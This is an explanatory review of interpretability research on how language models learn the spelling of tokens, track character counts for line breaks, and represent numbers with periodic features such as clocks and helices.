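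A model can also learn about a token's letters from grammar. About 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, because so many end in "-ly". A model needs to recognise adverbs to predict the next word, and doing so tells it something about their letters. Meaning helps a little too, since words that start with the same letters are sometimes related, such as "slip", "slide" and "slope".

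### Letters in the embeddings

Kaushal and Mahowald tested for this knowledge with probes. For each letter, they trained a small neural network to predict from a token's embedding alone whether the token contains that letter. They reported F1 scores, which fall with both missed letters and false alarms. Half the test tokens contained the letter, so guessing would score about 50. Every language model they tested scored higher, and a multilingual model also did so for Arabic, Cyrillic and Devanagari characters. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had the highest score, 93.7.

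That figure is probably too high. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026), Sato and Sasano noticed that Kaushal and Mahowald's letter-by-letter results reach this level only for z. When they repeated the test over the whole alphabet, GPT-J scored 88.0%. Longer tokens are also more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can do fairly well just by detecting length. With the lengths matched, the score fell to 84.0%, which is still far above chance. In *Models in a Spelling Bee* (2022), Itay Itzhak and Omer Levy tried the harder task of reconstructing whole spellings from embeddings, and partly succeeded.

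To see how much grammar contributes, Kaushal and Mahowald gave the same kind of probe only a token's likely part of speech and type of name. It scored 61, so grammar explains some but not most of the result. They also trained simple word embeddings on text with some words randomly resegmented. Resegmenting 5% of the words raised the probe's score from 63.2 to 66.0, but resegmenting half lowered it to 62.3, perhaps because each token then appeared less often in a small corpus. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports that varying segmentation during pretraining also helps full language models learn about spelling.

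### Taking the clues away

To separate the clues, Sato and Sasano trained small GPT-style models on web text and on two altered versions of it. In the first, they gave every vocabulary item a random new spelling and used it consistently, which preserves grammar and context but breaks any link between spelling and meaning. In the second, they replaced every letter at random each time it occurred. They trained on each version once with byte-pair encoding and once with whole words as tokens. The table shows how often a probe correctly judged whether a token contained a letter.

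| Tokens | Original text (%) | Consistent random spellings (%) | Random letters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 66.7 | 53.8 | 58.2 |
| Whole words | 61.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

When tokens were whole words, breaking the link between spelling and meaning removed all the letter information the probe could detect. The 58.2% result for random letters is surprising because that text contains no spelling patterns.

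Some of what a model learns about letters comes from the tokeniser's merge rules. Suppose a tokeniser merges "t" and "h" early. Within a word, tokens ending in "t" will then seldom come before tokens starting with "h", because the two letters would usually have merged. All tokens ending in "t" share this pattern, and a model trained to predict the next token will learn it. Sato and Sasano confirmed this with a tokeniser whose rules they wrote themselves. The probe reached 62.4% on random letters, and dropped to 50.1% when they replaced each token with a random one of the same length.

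English spelling also restricts which letters can follow one another. To measure this effect without merge rules, Sato and Sasano cut words into blocks of three letters, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The probe scored 80.3% on blocks from inside words and 50.1% on blocks that begin a word. They attribute the difference to the first block having no preceding block to narrow down its letters. But the letters in "ent" also restrict which blocks can follow, and a model that predicts the next token ought to learn from that, so a chance-level score is hard to explain.

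Removing inflections from the corpus lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, and removing both inflections and endings such as "-ly" lowered it by 3.9. These comparisons may not be exact, because the paper describes the tokeniser for those runs in two incompatible ways.

### Why spelling is easier than editing

A model that can spell a word may still fail at other tasks involving its letters. Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024) showed this with CUTE, a set of tests on the make-up of words. Sato and Sasano summarise the results as showing that models were fairly good at recognising what a word contains but often failed to insert or reorder letters. Hiraoka and Inui (2025) report in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* that models can also spell a token from start to finish but fail to name the letter at a given position.

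Hiraoka and Inui gave four models, each with about 7 billion parameters, a few spelling examples, such as "hello : h e l l o", and then a single token of at least five letters to spell. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens perfectly, while Amber, which has a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.9%. The researchers then trained probes to predict the letter at each position from the token's embedding. For the three models with large vocabularies, the probes identified the first letter more than 80% of the time but did steadily worse on later letters. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that embeddings do not fully encode spelling and that higher layers have to reconstruct it.

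This result can be read another way, because the test used tokens that were absent from the probes' training data. A probe could therefore succeed only if tokens with similar spellings had similar embeddings. The model can work without that similarity, because each embedding identifies its token uniquely and a later layer can use it to retrieve a spelling that the model has memorised, much as a reader can find a book from a catalogue number that doesn't describe it.

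The rest of the evidence fits this reading. Hiraoka and Inui also probed the hidden state just before each letter. In Llama, the probe's accuracy rose sharply just before the halfway layer. In three of the four models, this jump came at the layer where attention to the original token was strongest, which suggests that attention heads fetch information about the token around when the model works out the next letter. But Amber didn't follow this pattern, and attention weights show only where a head reads from.

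This may also explain why spelling is easier than editing. Once a model has written "t o", the text shows how far it has got, and the letters so far narrow down the next one. After "l i b e r", for example, "t" is a good guess even without any information about the token. A model asked for the third letter of "token" has neither aid, so it has to find the position and retrieve the letter within one pass.

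### A sudden and late ability

In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) studied when models acquire character knowledge during training. To remove most of the clues that ordinary language provides, they built vocabularies of random strings, each four, six or eight characters long. They trained the models only on 19 kinds of exercise, 12 about characters and 7 about whole words. One exercise removes a given letter from a sentence of 16 random words. Any string outside the vocabulary appears as single characters, so words that lose a letter are split up while the rest stay whole. This gradually reveals which tokens contain which letters.

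Accuracy on the character exercises stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly. The rise came later with larger vocabularies and longer tokens. The table shows the number of training steps before accuracy passed 0.5% with four-character tokens. An answer counted as correct only if every character was right. In the last column, the model had a small extra module that let each token attend to its own characters.

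| Vocabulary | Parameters (millions) | Steps, standard model | Steps, with character module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 10 | over 750,000 | 77,000 |
| 8,192 | 45 | 180,000 | 53,000 |
| 8,192 | 150 | 81,000 | 20,000 |
| 16,384 | 10 | over 750,000 | 110,000 |
| 16,384 | 45 | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 16,384 | 150 | 110,000 | 45,000 |

Cosma and colleagues explain the jump with percolation theory, which describes how a network becomes connected as links are added. Here the links join tokens to their characters, and the ability appears once the model has learned enough of them. The theory predicts a delay proportional to

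√(vocabulary size × characters per token)

Doubling the vocabulary should therefore multiply the delay by 1.41. In the table, the ratio is 1.44 for the 45-million-parameter model and 1.36 for the largest, which is good agreement for such a simple formula. But the delay also fell by more than half between those two models, which the formula doesn't account for because it has no term for model size.

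Their explanation of why learning is slow is less convincing. They argue that a word's context has almost no mutual information with its characters, meaning that the context barely helps to predict them. That can't be literally true, because a spelling determines its word, so any context that makes "Paris" likely makes the letters P-a-r-i-s equally likely. The difficulty is that text rarely connects a token's ID with the IDs of single letters. Sato and Sasano's results show that ordinary text provides some of these connections, which the random strings lack. The delays therefore show how long a model takes to learn when the exercises are almost its only evidence. When Cosma and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences and the tokenisers of GPT-2 and Llama 2, their standard model didn't learn the character exercises at all, but they had trained it on the same kinds of exercises.

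### Counting characters to break a line

Information about characters is much more useful for predicting some kinds of text than others. Old emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, and to predict where a line ends, a model has to track how many characters it already contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Anthropic, which made the model and employs the researchers, first published the study in October 2025.

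One of their prompts has a limit of 50 characters per line, which the model can infer only from the earlier line breaks. The last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called" and is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum", which would bring the line to 52 characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word should be "tin", which fits on the same line.

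The calculation starts with the embeddings, which contain the length of each token. Attention heads in the first layer then combine these lengths. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends to the preceding line break, and after that it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Between them, the heads produce an estimate that amounts to

characters so far ≈ 4 × number of tokens + correction for long and short tokens

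where 4 is roughly the average token length. Suppose there are ten tokens in the line. The first guess is 40, and if the tokens are slightly longer than average, the correction might raise it to 42. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads across the first two layers account for 97%.

Gurnee and colleagues could read the count off the hidden state with a simple linear probe, but the model doesn't store it along a single direction. When they averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. This curve keeps neighbouring counts distinct in a small space. On a straight line, either the vectors for high counts would have to be very long or neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart. Giving every count its own dimension would solve this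 but take up 150 dimensions.

At each line break, the model also computes the line width, measured as the number of characters since the previous break, and represents it on a similar curve. Certain attention heads then compare this width with the current character count. Each head multiplies the vector for the count by one matrix and the vector for the width by another, and attends more strongly the more closely the results align. In these heads, the matrices rotate the curves so that a count aligns with a width slightly larger than itself. The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width. A single head would not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets together give a precise count.

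Finally, the model compares the space left on the line with the length of the next word. It represents the two in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary that Gurnee and colleagues derived from average vectors ranked a real line break above a non-break 91% of the time.

To check that the model uses the curve, they first deleted the dimensions that contain it. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. They then altered the count in the aluminium prompt. If μ₄₂ is the average hidden state at 42 characters and μ_c the average at some other count c, the change is

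new hidden state = old hidden state − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They applied it in three early layers at the last two tokens, adjusting the earlier token's count to match. The probability of a line break varied with c, and changing only the six dimensions was enough to produce this effect.

They also misled the model with ordinary text. In records of changes to computer code, the string "@@" marks a place where it can make sense to start counting. When they inserted it into the aluminium prompt without changing the line's length, some of the counting heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line. They tried 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly strings common in code.

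If every token were one character long, the number of tokens since the last line break would be the character count. The embeddings contain token lengths, and the heads correct for them, only because tokens differ in length. A character-level model would still have to compare the count with the line width, because the width comes from the layout of the text. It would also have to estimate the length of "aluminum" before writing its first letter, a difficulty Claude often avoids because it has a single token for the next word. Gurnee and colleagues leave open how Claude handles words of several tokens.

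### How many r's are in "strawberry"?

The line-breaking study suggests that the well-known failures at counting letters are less likely to reflect a limit on what a network can do. Claude adds up token lengths in a single pass, and it could count r's the same way if it had the number of r's in each token available. But fixed-width text rewards a model for learning token lengths on every line, while hardly any text rewards it for learning how many r's a token contains.

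A model can avoid the problem by writing the letters out. Each letter is then a separate token, so the model can count r's by counting identical tokens. The spelling still has to be right, and at Llama 3 8B's error rate in Hiraoka and Inui's test, a model would misspell about one token in eighteen. Because a chatbot that reasons in writing can spell the word out first, its correct answer is weak evidence about what its network computes in one pass. A test of that would have to require the number as the first token of the answer.

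*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports informal tests of chatbots from November 2025. The leading chatbots correctly counted the r's in "strawberry", but small changes to the question could still cause errors. Gemini failed when the word had an extra r and the question included a parenthesis. The paper also argues, from conversations recorded in January 2026, that developers had trained recent models on this question. These failures were selected, so they give no error rate, and later models may well do better. They still show that success on one famous word is a poor measure of character knowledge.

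People often dismiss failures at letter counting as irrelevant, so Hou, Hu and Zhang built *SubTokenTest* around practical tasks that depend on individual characters, such as reading maps drawn in text and interpreting tables. *CharBench* (2025) tests letter counting and letter location separately, and the models it covered averaged 50.3% accuracy. It also casts doubt on tokenisation as the explanation for the failures, because the tokenisation properties usually blamed correlated less strongly with performance than other properties did.

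This finding could still be consistent with *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which reports that byte-level models can do far better on questions about characters. *CharBench* compares questions that all reach a model as tokens. If hiding letters inside tokens makes every word harder to about the same degree, the way a particular word is split could matter little even though tokenisation causes much of the difficulty.

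## Where do the repeating patterns in number representations come from?

Llama 3's tokeniser has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, so the model has to learn from context how "137" is related to "136" or "7", just as it has to learn how words are related. When researchers arrange the learned embeddings in numerical order, they find patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Ten is the base of our numerals, and 2 and 5 are its factors, so the patterns look as if they come from decimal notation.

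### Numbers on a clock

To see what such a pattern is good for, suppose a model stores each number n as three values:

(n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10))

The first value records the size of the number. The other two place it on a clock face with ten hours, so 17 and 27 both land on 7. Researchers call these wave-like values Fourier features, after the mathematical method that breaks a signal into waves.

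Adding a number on the ten-hour clock turns the hand forward by that many hours. For 17 + 5, the hand starts at 7 and moves five hours, past the top of the dial, to 2, so the sum ends in 2. The model then needs only a rough estimate of the sum. If it can tell that the sum is between 18 and 26, the answer must be 22, the only number in that range that ends in 2.

A wave that repeats over a long interval can't replace one that repeats over a short interval, because it hardly helps to choose between neighboring numbers. If a wave peaks at 108, the sum of 15 and 93, and repeats every 520 numbers, its value at 109 is still 99.99% of the peak. A wave that repeats every 10 numbers has dropped to 81% by then, and one that repeats every 2 has reached its lowest point.

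*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar division of labour. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260, so that every number and every answer was a single token. It got 99.74% of unseen sums right. With the logit lens, they found that the model's predictions between layers 20 and 30 were rarely correct but often within 10 of the answer. Later layers determined the exact number. For example, the sum of 15 and 93 is even, and the MLP neurons in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers.

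To test whether the model needs these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of what the attention heads and MLP neurons add to the hidden state. Fast waves here repeat about every ten numbers or sooner. The table shows the model's accuracy after filtering.

| Filtered component | Without slow waves (%) | Without fast waves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 99.1 | 78.4 |
| MLP neurons | 35.9 | 98.1 |
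| Both | 5.9 | 27.1 |

The errors fit the clock picture. Without slow waves in the MLP neurons, the model still got the last digit right but missed by 10, 50 or 100. Without fast waves in the attention heads, it missed by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLP neurons mainly estimate the size and the attention heads mainly find the last digit. The bottom row suggests that these roles overlap. Removing the fast waves from the MLP neurons alone barely lowers accuracy, but removing them once the attention heads have lost theirs lowers it by about 50 points, so the MLP neurons seem to serve as a partial backup for the attention heads.

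They also examined models that they had not fine-tuned. Of the errors that GPT-J made with four solved examples in its prompt, 93% were off by a multiple of 10. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which received no examples, the figure was 100%. We'd expect such errors from a model that finds the last digit separately, but a model that adds column by column and gets a carry wrong would make them too. The errors are therefore little evidence of how the two closed models add.

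### A helix for every number

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning, on sums of two numbers below 100. They approximated the hidden state for each number a by a weighted combination of nine functions:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

They call the whole combination a helix, the curve traced by a point that circles a line while moving steadily along it. A good fit alone would not show that the model uses the helix, so they tested it with activation patching. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the hidden state at that number with the helix for the right one. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21. Patching in the real hidden state raised it by 8.34, while a polynomial with the same number of terms raised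 it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

They then traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The MLP neurons of layers 14 to 18 build a new helix for the sum, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks. The obvious way to combine two clocks is the identity

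cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b)

but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this step in the network. They know what goes in and what comes out of it, which leaves room for some other way of combining the two. The evidence was also weaker for Llama than for the other two models.

Two details connect the helix to decimal notation. The formula includes a period of 100 partly because our number system is base ten, so that period is to some extent an assumption. The stronger evidence is that GPT-J's representations change smoothly along their main direction of variation from 0 to 99, then jump at 100. The numbers 99 and 100 differ by one, just as 98 and 99 do, and GPT-J has a single token for each of them, but 100 takes three digits to write and 99 takes only two.

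The helix is also only part of the representation. When Kantamneni and Tegmark tested it on other tasks, it worked well for subtraction, but a general-purpose summary of the hidden states worked better for multiplying by 1.5 and dividing by 5.

### A strong pattern can be useless

Both studies show that a model can use periodic features, but not where those features come from. To find out, Fu and colleagues first separated two things that earlier researchers had tended to treat as one.

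The first is the Fourier spectrum, which measures how strongly the embeddings repeat at each frequency. If e(n) is the embedding of n and there are N numbers, then

F(ν) = (1/√N) × Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn)

and the power at frequency ν is the squared length of F(ν). A pattern that repeats every T numbers shows up at ν = 1/T. For example, if the embeddings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are the single values 1, −1, 1 and −1, the power is 4 at ν = 1/2 and zero at every other frequency. A spike is a frequency with much more power than its neighbours.

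The second is whether a linear probe can tell from the embedding of n what remainder n leaves after division by T. For T = 10, that means reading off the last digit. Chance is 50% for T = 2 but 10% for T = 10, so Fu and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which puts all the periods on one scale:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

It is 0 at chance and 100% for a perfect probe. An accuracy of 55% at T = 10 gives a κ of 50%.

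Fu and colleagues proved that numbers grouped by their remainder modulo T can be linearly separable only if the spectrum has power at period T or its harmonics, but that this power doesn't guarantee separability. The power is necessary because without it all the groups have the same average embedding, and no linear classifier can fully separate groups with the same average. The paper slightly overstates this by claiming that no linear probe can beat chance. If 0, 1, 2 and 3 have the embeddings −1, 0, 1 and 0, there is no power at period 2, yet the rule "even if above 0.5, otherwise odd" gets three of the four right. The overstatement doesn't affect their experiments, because their probe, logistic regression, learns nothing from groups with equal averages.

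The second half rests on an example. Write each number as n = r + mT, where r is its remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T before it, and give it the one-dimensional embedding

e(n) = Ar + Bm

The table works this out for the numbers 0 to 7 with T = 2 and A = 1.

| n | r | m | e(n) if B = 0.1 | e(n) if B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
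| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 21 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 0.3 | 30 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 1.3 | 31 |

With B = 0.1, every even number lies below 0.5 and every odd number above it, so one cut-off separates them. With B = 10, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, and the best cut-off classifies five of the eight correctly. The power at period 2 is the same in both columns because it depends on the total for the odd numbers minus the total for the even ones. That difference is 4 in both cases, so the power is 4²/8 = 2. The same construction for the numbers 0 to 999 and a period of 10 can produce a spike of any height, even though no linear classifier gets more than 10.9% of last digits right.

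Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a probe can search for a direction that separates numbers by their last digit. The probe fails if numbers with the same last digit vary too much along the directions that carry the periodic signal.

### What the text contributes

To find the source of both properties, Fu and colleagues used the corpus ablations described at the start. The network was a transformer, the design of attention heads and MLP neurons that most large language models share, with Llama 3's tokeniser. In two of the conditions, they left the text unchanged but restricted attention. With one number per sequence, each number could exchange information with the words around it but not with any other number. With a two-token context, each token could receive information only from the token just before it.

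The table shows how well a probe could then read the last digit from the embeddings. The last column converts κ back to ordinary accuracy.

| Training condition | κ for the last digit (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 | 86.9 |
| At most eight numbers per sequence | 77.2 | 79.5 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 | 74.8 |
| At most two numbers per sequence | 53.0 | 57.7 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 | 56.5 |
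| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4 | 52.7 |
| One number per sequence | 45.0 | 50.5 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 | 46.5 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 | 35.9 |
| Numbers drawn at random by frequency | about 0 | about 10 |

The spectrum hardly changed from one row to the next. Even the model that saw only randomly drawn numbers developed spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, so number frequencies alone can produce them. Fu and colleagues confirmed this without a model. They computed the spectrum of how often each number appears in the corpus and found the same spikes. People write round numbers such as 20 and 50 more often than 21 and 53, and a token's frequency influences its embedding.

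Frequency alone does not produce separable classes, and no other single ingredient accounts for them. With one number per sequence, the model can learn only from the words near that number, and it still gets half the last digits right. Ordinary words carry some hints, such as "about", which makes a round number more likely, or words indicating a price, which make a final 9 more likely. A single neighbouring token is enough to get 46.5% right, though that token may be a unit, a punctuation mark or another part of the same numeral. Increasing the count from one number per sequence to eight improves the result considerably, which shows that the model also learns from other numbers in the same passage.

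The score for swapped numbers is harder to interpret. These models were trained on realistic runs of numbers next to the wrong words, which made the text misleading. Their low score may therefore understate how much a model can learn from the numbers alone.

The models did much worse on some remainders than on others. On the original text, κ was 96.1% for odd and even and 85.4% for the last digit, but only 34.9% for division by 4 and close to zero for 3, 7 and 9. It was only 63.5% for division by 5, even though the last digit determines the remainder. A linear probe for this remainder has to group 3 with 8, which sit on opposite sides of a ten-hour clock, so it needs a separate five-hour clock, and that clock was less well developed. A low score on such a probe therefore doesn't mean the information is missing.

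These results could reflect a limitation of small models, so Fu and colleagues also probed eight published models. The table shows κ for three of them.

| Model | Parameters | Last digit (%) | Division by 3 (%) | Division by 7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 99.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 |

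A number's last digit gives no information about its remainder after division by 3 or 7. Adding up the digits gives the remainder for 3, but there is no comparably simple rule for 7. So the embeddings of larger models contain arithmetical structure that doesn't follow from how decimal numerals look, and Fu and colleagues don't identify what in the training text leads to it. Most of the models still showed no structure based on remainders after division by 7. For numbers of up to six digits, which take two or three tokens, the last digit could also be recovered almost perfectly from hidden states in the middle of the smaller models, but results for 7 were at chance.

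Separable classes may help a model learn arithmetic. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of their own models on sums of six-digit and nine-digit numbers, the one that had been trained on the original text learned much faster than the one that had been trained on randomly drawn numbers. The embeddings may not fully explain the difference, because the second model's training data also lacked any sensible use of numbers.

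### Same text, different network

Fu and colleagues found that the training text and its notation can account for the spikes but not for the separable classes, which also depend on the kind of network. They trained a 12-layer LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward, on the same tokens as the transformer. Its spikes were more prominent than the transformer's, but the probe scored no better than chance on it or on a 4-layer LSTM.

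The LSTM has the problem shown in the example with B = 10. Numbers with the same last digit differed so much along the directions needed to separate the classes that the classes overlapped. By Fu and colleagues' measure, the best single direction separated the classes about a hundred times less well than in the transformer. The LSTM's spectrum also closely resembles that of the raw frequencies, so the LSTM may have learned little about numbers beyond how common each one is.

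Fu and colleagues fixed much of this by giving the 12-layer LSTM residual connections, which transformers also have. With residual connections, each layer adds a correction to the old hidden state instead of replacing it. The change raised κ to 85% for odd and even and 39% for the last digit.

The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training, also matters. The transformer scored 85.4% for the last digit with an optimiser called Muon and 72.1% with the more common AdamW. Gated DeltaNet, a more recent recurrent design, also did better with Muon (77.8% against 69.7%), but Mamba-2, another recurrent design, did better with AdamW (80.1% against 76.7%). These models all read the same numerals in the same tokens, so notation does not explain the differences between them.

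### Learning from sums alone

A model can also learn periodic features without any ordinary text, but whether it does depends on the tokeniser. Fu and colleagues trained transformers of the same size from scratch on addition alone. In one task, the numbers had up to nine digits and were split into three-digit tokens. In the other, every number and every sum was below 1,000 and so fitted in a single token.

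The nine-digit models developed sharp spikes and near-perfect probe scores for 2, 5 and 10, regardless of optimiser. The single-token models' spectra varied with the optimiser and the random starting values, and their probe scores stayed at chance. With AdamW, one run learned to add pairs of numbers it had not seen before, and another never did.

The difference comes from what happens at the boundary of a token. To add 1,700 and 2,600, a model that works in groups of three digits has to add 700 and 600, write "300" and carry 1. In general, each group of the answer is

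c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

so 300 and 1,300 must lead to the same output token. On a clock with 1,000 hours they are the same point, and also on any clock whose number of hours divides 1,000, such as 2, 5 or 10. These models use one table of vectors for both reading and writing numbers, so the pressure to produce the right output token shapes the embeddings directly. If every sum fits in one token, nothing ever wraps around. The model sees only that one symbol and another symbol give a third, and a clock is just one of many ways to learn that.

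This explains why GPT-2-XL developed no periodic features when Zhou and colleagues trained it from scratch on their sums. All their numbers were single tokens, so the task didn't push the model to develop such features. It reached only 94.4% accuracy and often missed by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached just 54%. But when they gave it the number embeddings of a model trained on ordinary text, kept those fixed and trained everything else from scratch, it reached 100% in all five runs. The periodic features therefore came from the text, and a network that starts with them can learn a method that it doesn't learn from the sums alone.

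Nine-digit sums differ from three-digit sums in more than their tokens, so Fu and colleagues ran a closer comparison on six-digit sums. One tokeniser split the numbers into groups of three digits, and the other kept almost every number whole. Only the first led to spikes and separable classes. However, keeping six-digit numbers whole requires about a million number tokens, so each appears far less often in training, which may partly explain why the second tokeniser failed to produce these patterns.

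Finally, they changed the notation itself and trained models on six-digit sums in base 10, base 15 and base 16.

| Base | Separable classes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | none |

Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. If a base is the product of two numbers with no common factor, each digit has a unique pair of remainders when divided by those two numbers. In base 10, for example, 7 is the only digit that is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. A model can therefore add the remainders for 2 and for 5 separately and combine the results. Base 16 can't be split this way because 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2.

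The explanation fits all three bases, but it is incomplete. In any base, whether a sum is odd or even depends only on whether the numbers added are odd or even, so a model could have learned this separately and benefited from it. Three bases are also a small sample for a rule about factors. The theory predicts separable classes for 3 and 4 in base 12 and none in base 9, which would be easy to test.

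The two kinds of experiment separate the effects of notation and segmentation unusually well. Changing the base changed which periods appeared, while switching from three-digit to six-digit tokens, which leaves the numerals unchanged, determined whether any pattern appeared at all. In models trained on ordinary text, the spikes at 2, 5 and 10 come from the written base and people's preference for round numbers. They appear in models with different tokenisers, including older word embeddings that treat each number as a word, and they persist when only the frequencies remain. Text written in base 15 would probably produce spikes at 3, 5 and 15, but the experiments with other bases used only sums.

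### Months in a circle

If raw frequencies produce the same spikes as a trained model, other structures inside language models might also reflect only token statistics. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that large models arrange the days and months in circles. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found a circle for the months without a large model, in word2vec-type embeddings that learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other in Wikipedia.

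In such embeddings, the inner product of two words' vectors approximates log [ P(a, b) / ( P(a) P(b) ) ], the measure of association that also appears in the proof behind the Platonic hypothesis. Suppose this value is 1 for the name of a season and itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. Then the vectors

winter (1, 0), spring (0, 1), summer (−1, 0), autumn (0, −1)

reproduce the whole table, and they form a square. With twelve months, the corners blend into a circle. All this takes is that the association between two months depends only on the time between them, so that December and January go together as much as June and July. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, and they checked that it holds approximately in Wikipedia.

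They also derived the full shape of the curve. If the association falls off exponentially with distance, the embeddings are a sum of waves, and a wave with wavenumber k (a measure of how fast it oscillates) has the amplitude

√( 2σ / (1 + σ²k²) )

where σ sets how far the association reaches. Slow waves are always stronger than fast ones. For months, the yearly wave dominates and gives the circle. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. The predicted shapes matched the internal vectors of large language models well.

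This theory explains how number embeddings capture size, but not why their spectrum has spikes. If the association between numbers depended only on their distance, 17 would resemble 24 more than 27, and the spectrum would fall smoothly with no peak at 10. The spikes show that decimal numerals break this symmetry, because 17 and 27 share a last digit. How often pairs of words occur together also doesn't explain everything a larger model learns about numbers. When Fu and colleagues trained word2vec and a transformer on the same text, word2vec scored 29.3% for the last digit and the transformer scored 85.4%.

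Karkada and colleagues then removed from their table of associations every entry that linked one month with another. They left out "May", and the other eleven months still formed a circle in the right order. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and words like "beach" show the reverse, so each month's place in the year can be recovered from thousands of other seasonal words. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

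The circle of months reflects statistics that come from the seasons rather than notation. Skiing, for example, happens in winter, and the statistics would keep their form if every month had a different name. The spikes in number embeddings have a different kind of cause, since forty objects are more worth mentioning than forty-one only because 40 is round in base ten.

A model might not calculate with the month circle, even though a circle would suit a problem such as finding the month five months after November. Karkada and colleagues also cite *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), in which Sheridan Feucht and colleagues report that Llama handles cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition. If they are right, decimal notation affects how Llama reasons even about things that people seldom write in digits.

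### Patterns in untrained networks

The most direct way to find out how much structure comes from the input is to examine an untrained network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) does this using a popular tool called the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large set of units, only a few of which may be active at once. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for one recognisable concept. To score a unit, they give a language model texts in which the unit was active and have it write a description of the unit. They then measure how well a language model can use the description to pick out the tokens that activate the unit.

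Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

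The control suggests that the random copies do so well because they still turn the same token into the same vector at the start, and later layers preserve much of the difference between tokens. An autoencoder can then find a unit that is active for, say, the word "river", and a description of that unit will be accurate. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each unit. In trained models, units in later layers responded to an increasingly wide range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, whereas in random models they still responded to only one token or a few.

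Heap and colleagues rightly present this as a criticism of the scores, not of everything researchers have found with sparse autoencoders. It is a weaker objection to the work on addition. A random network could well pass on a periodic pattern already in its embeddings, so finding the pattern in a later layer proves little. But Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the model's answers by replacing one number's helix with another's, which they couldn't have done in a random network because it doesn't produce correct answers in the first place.

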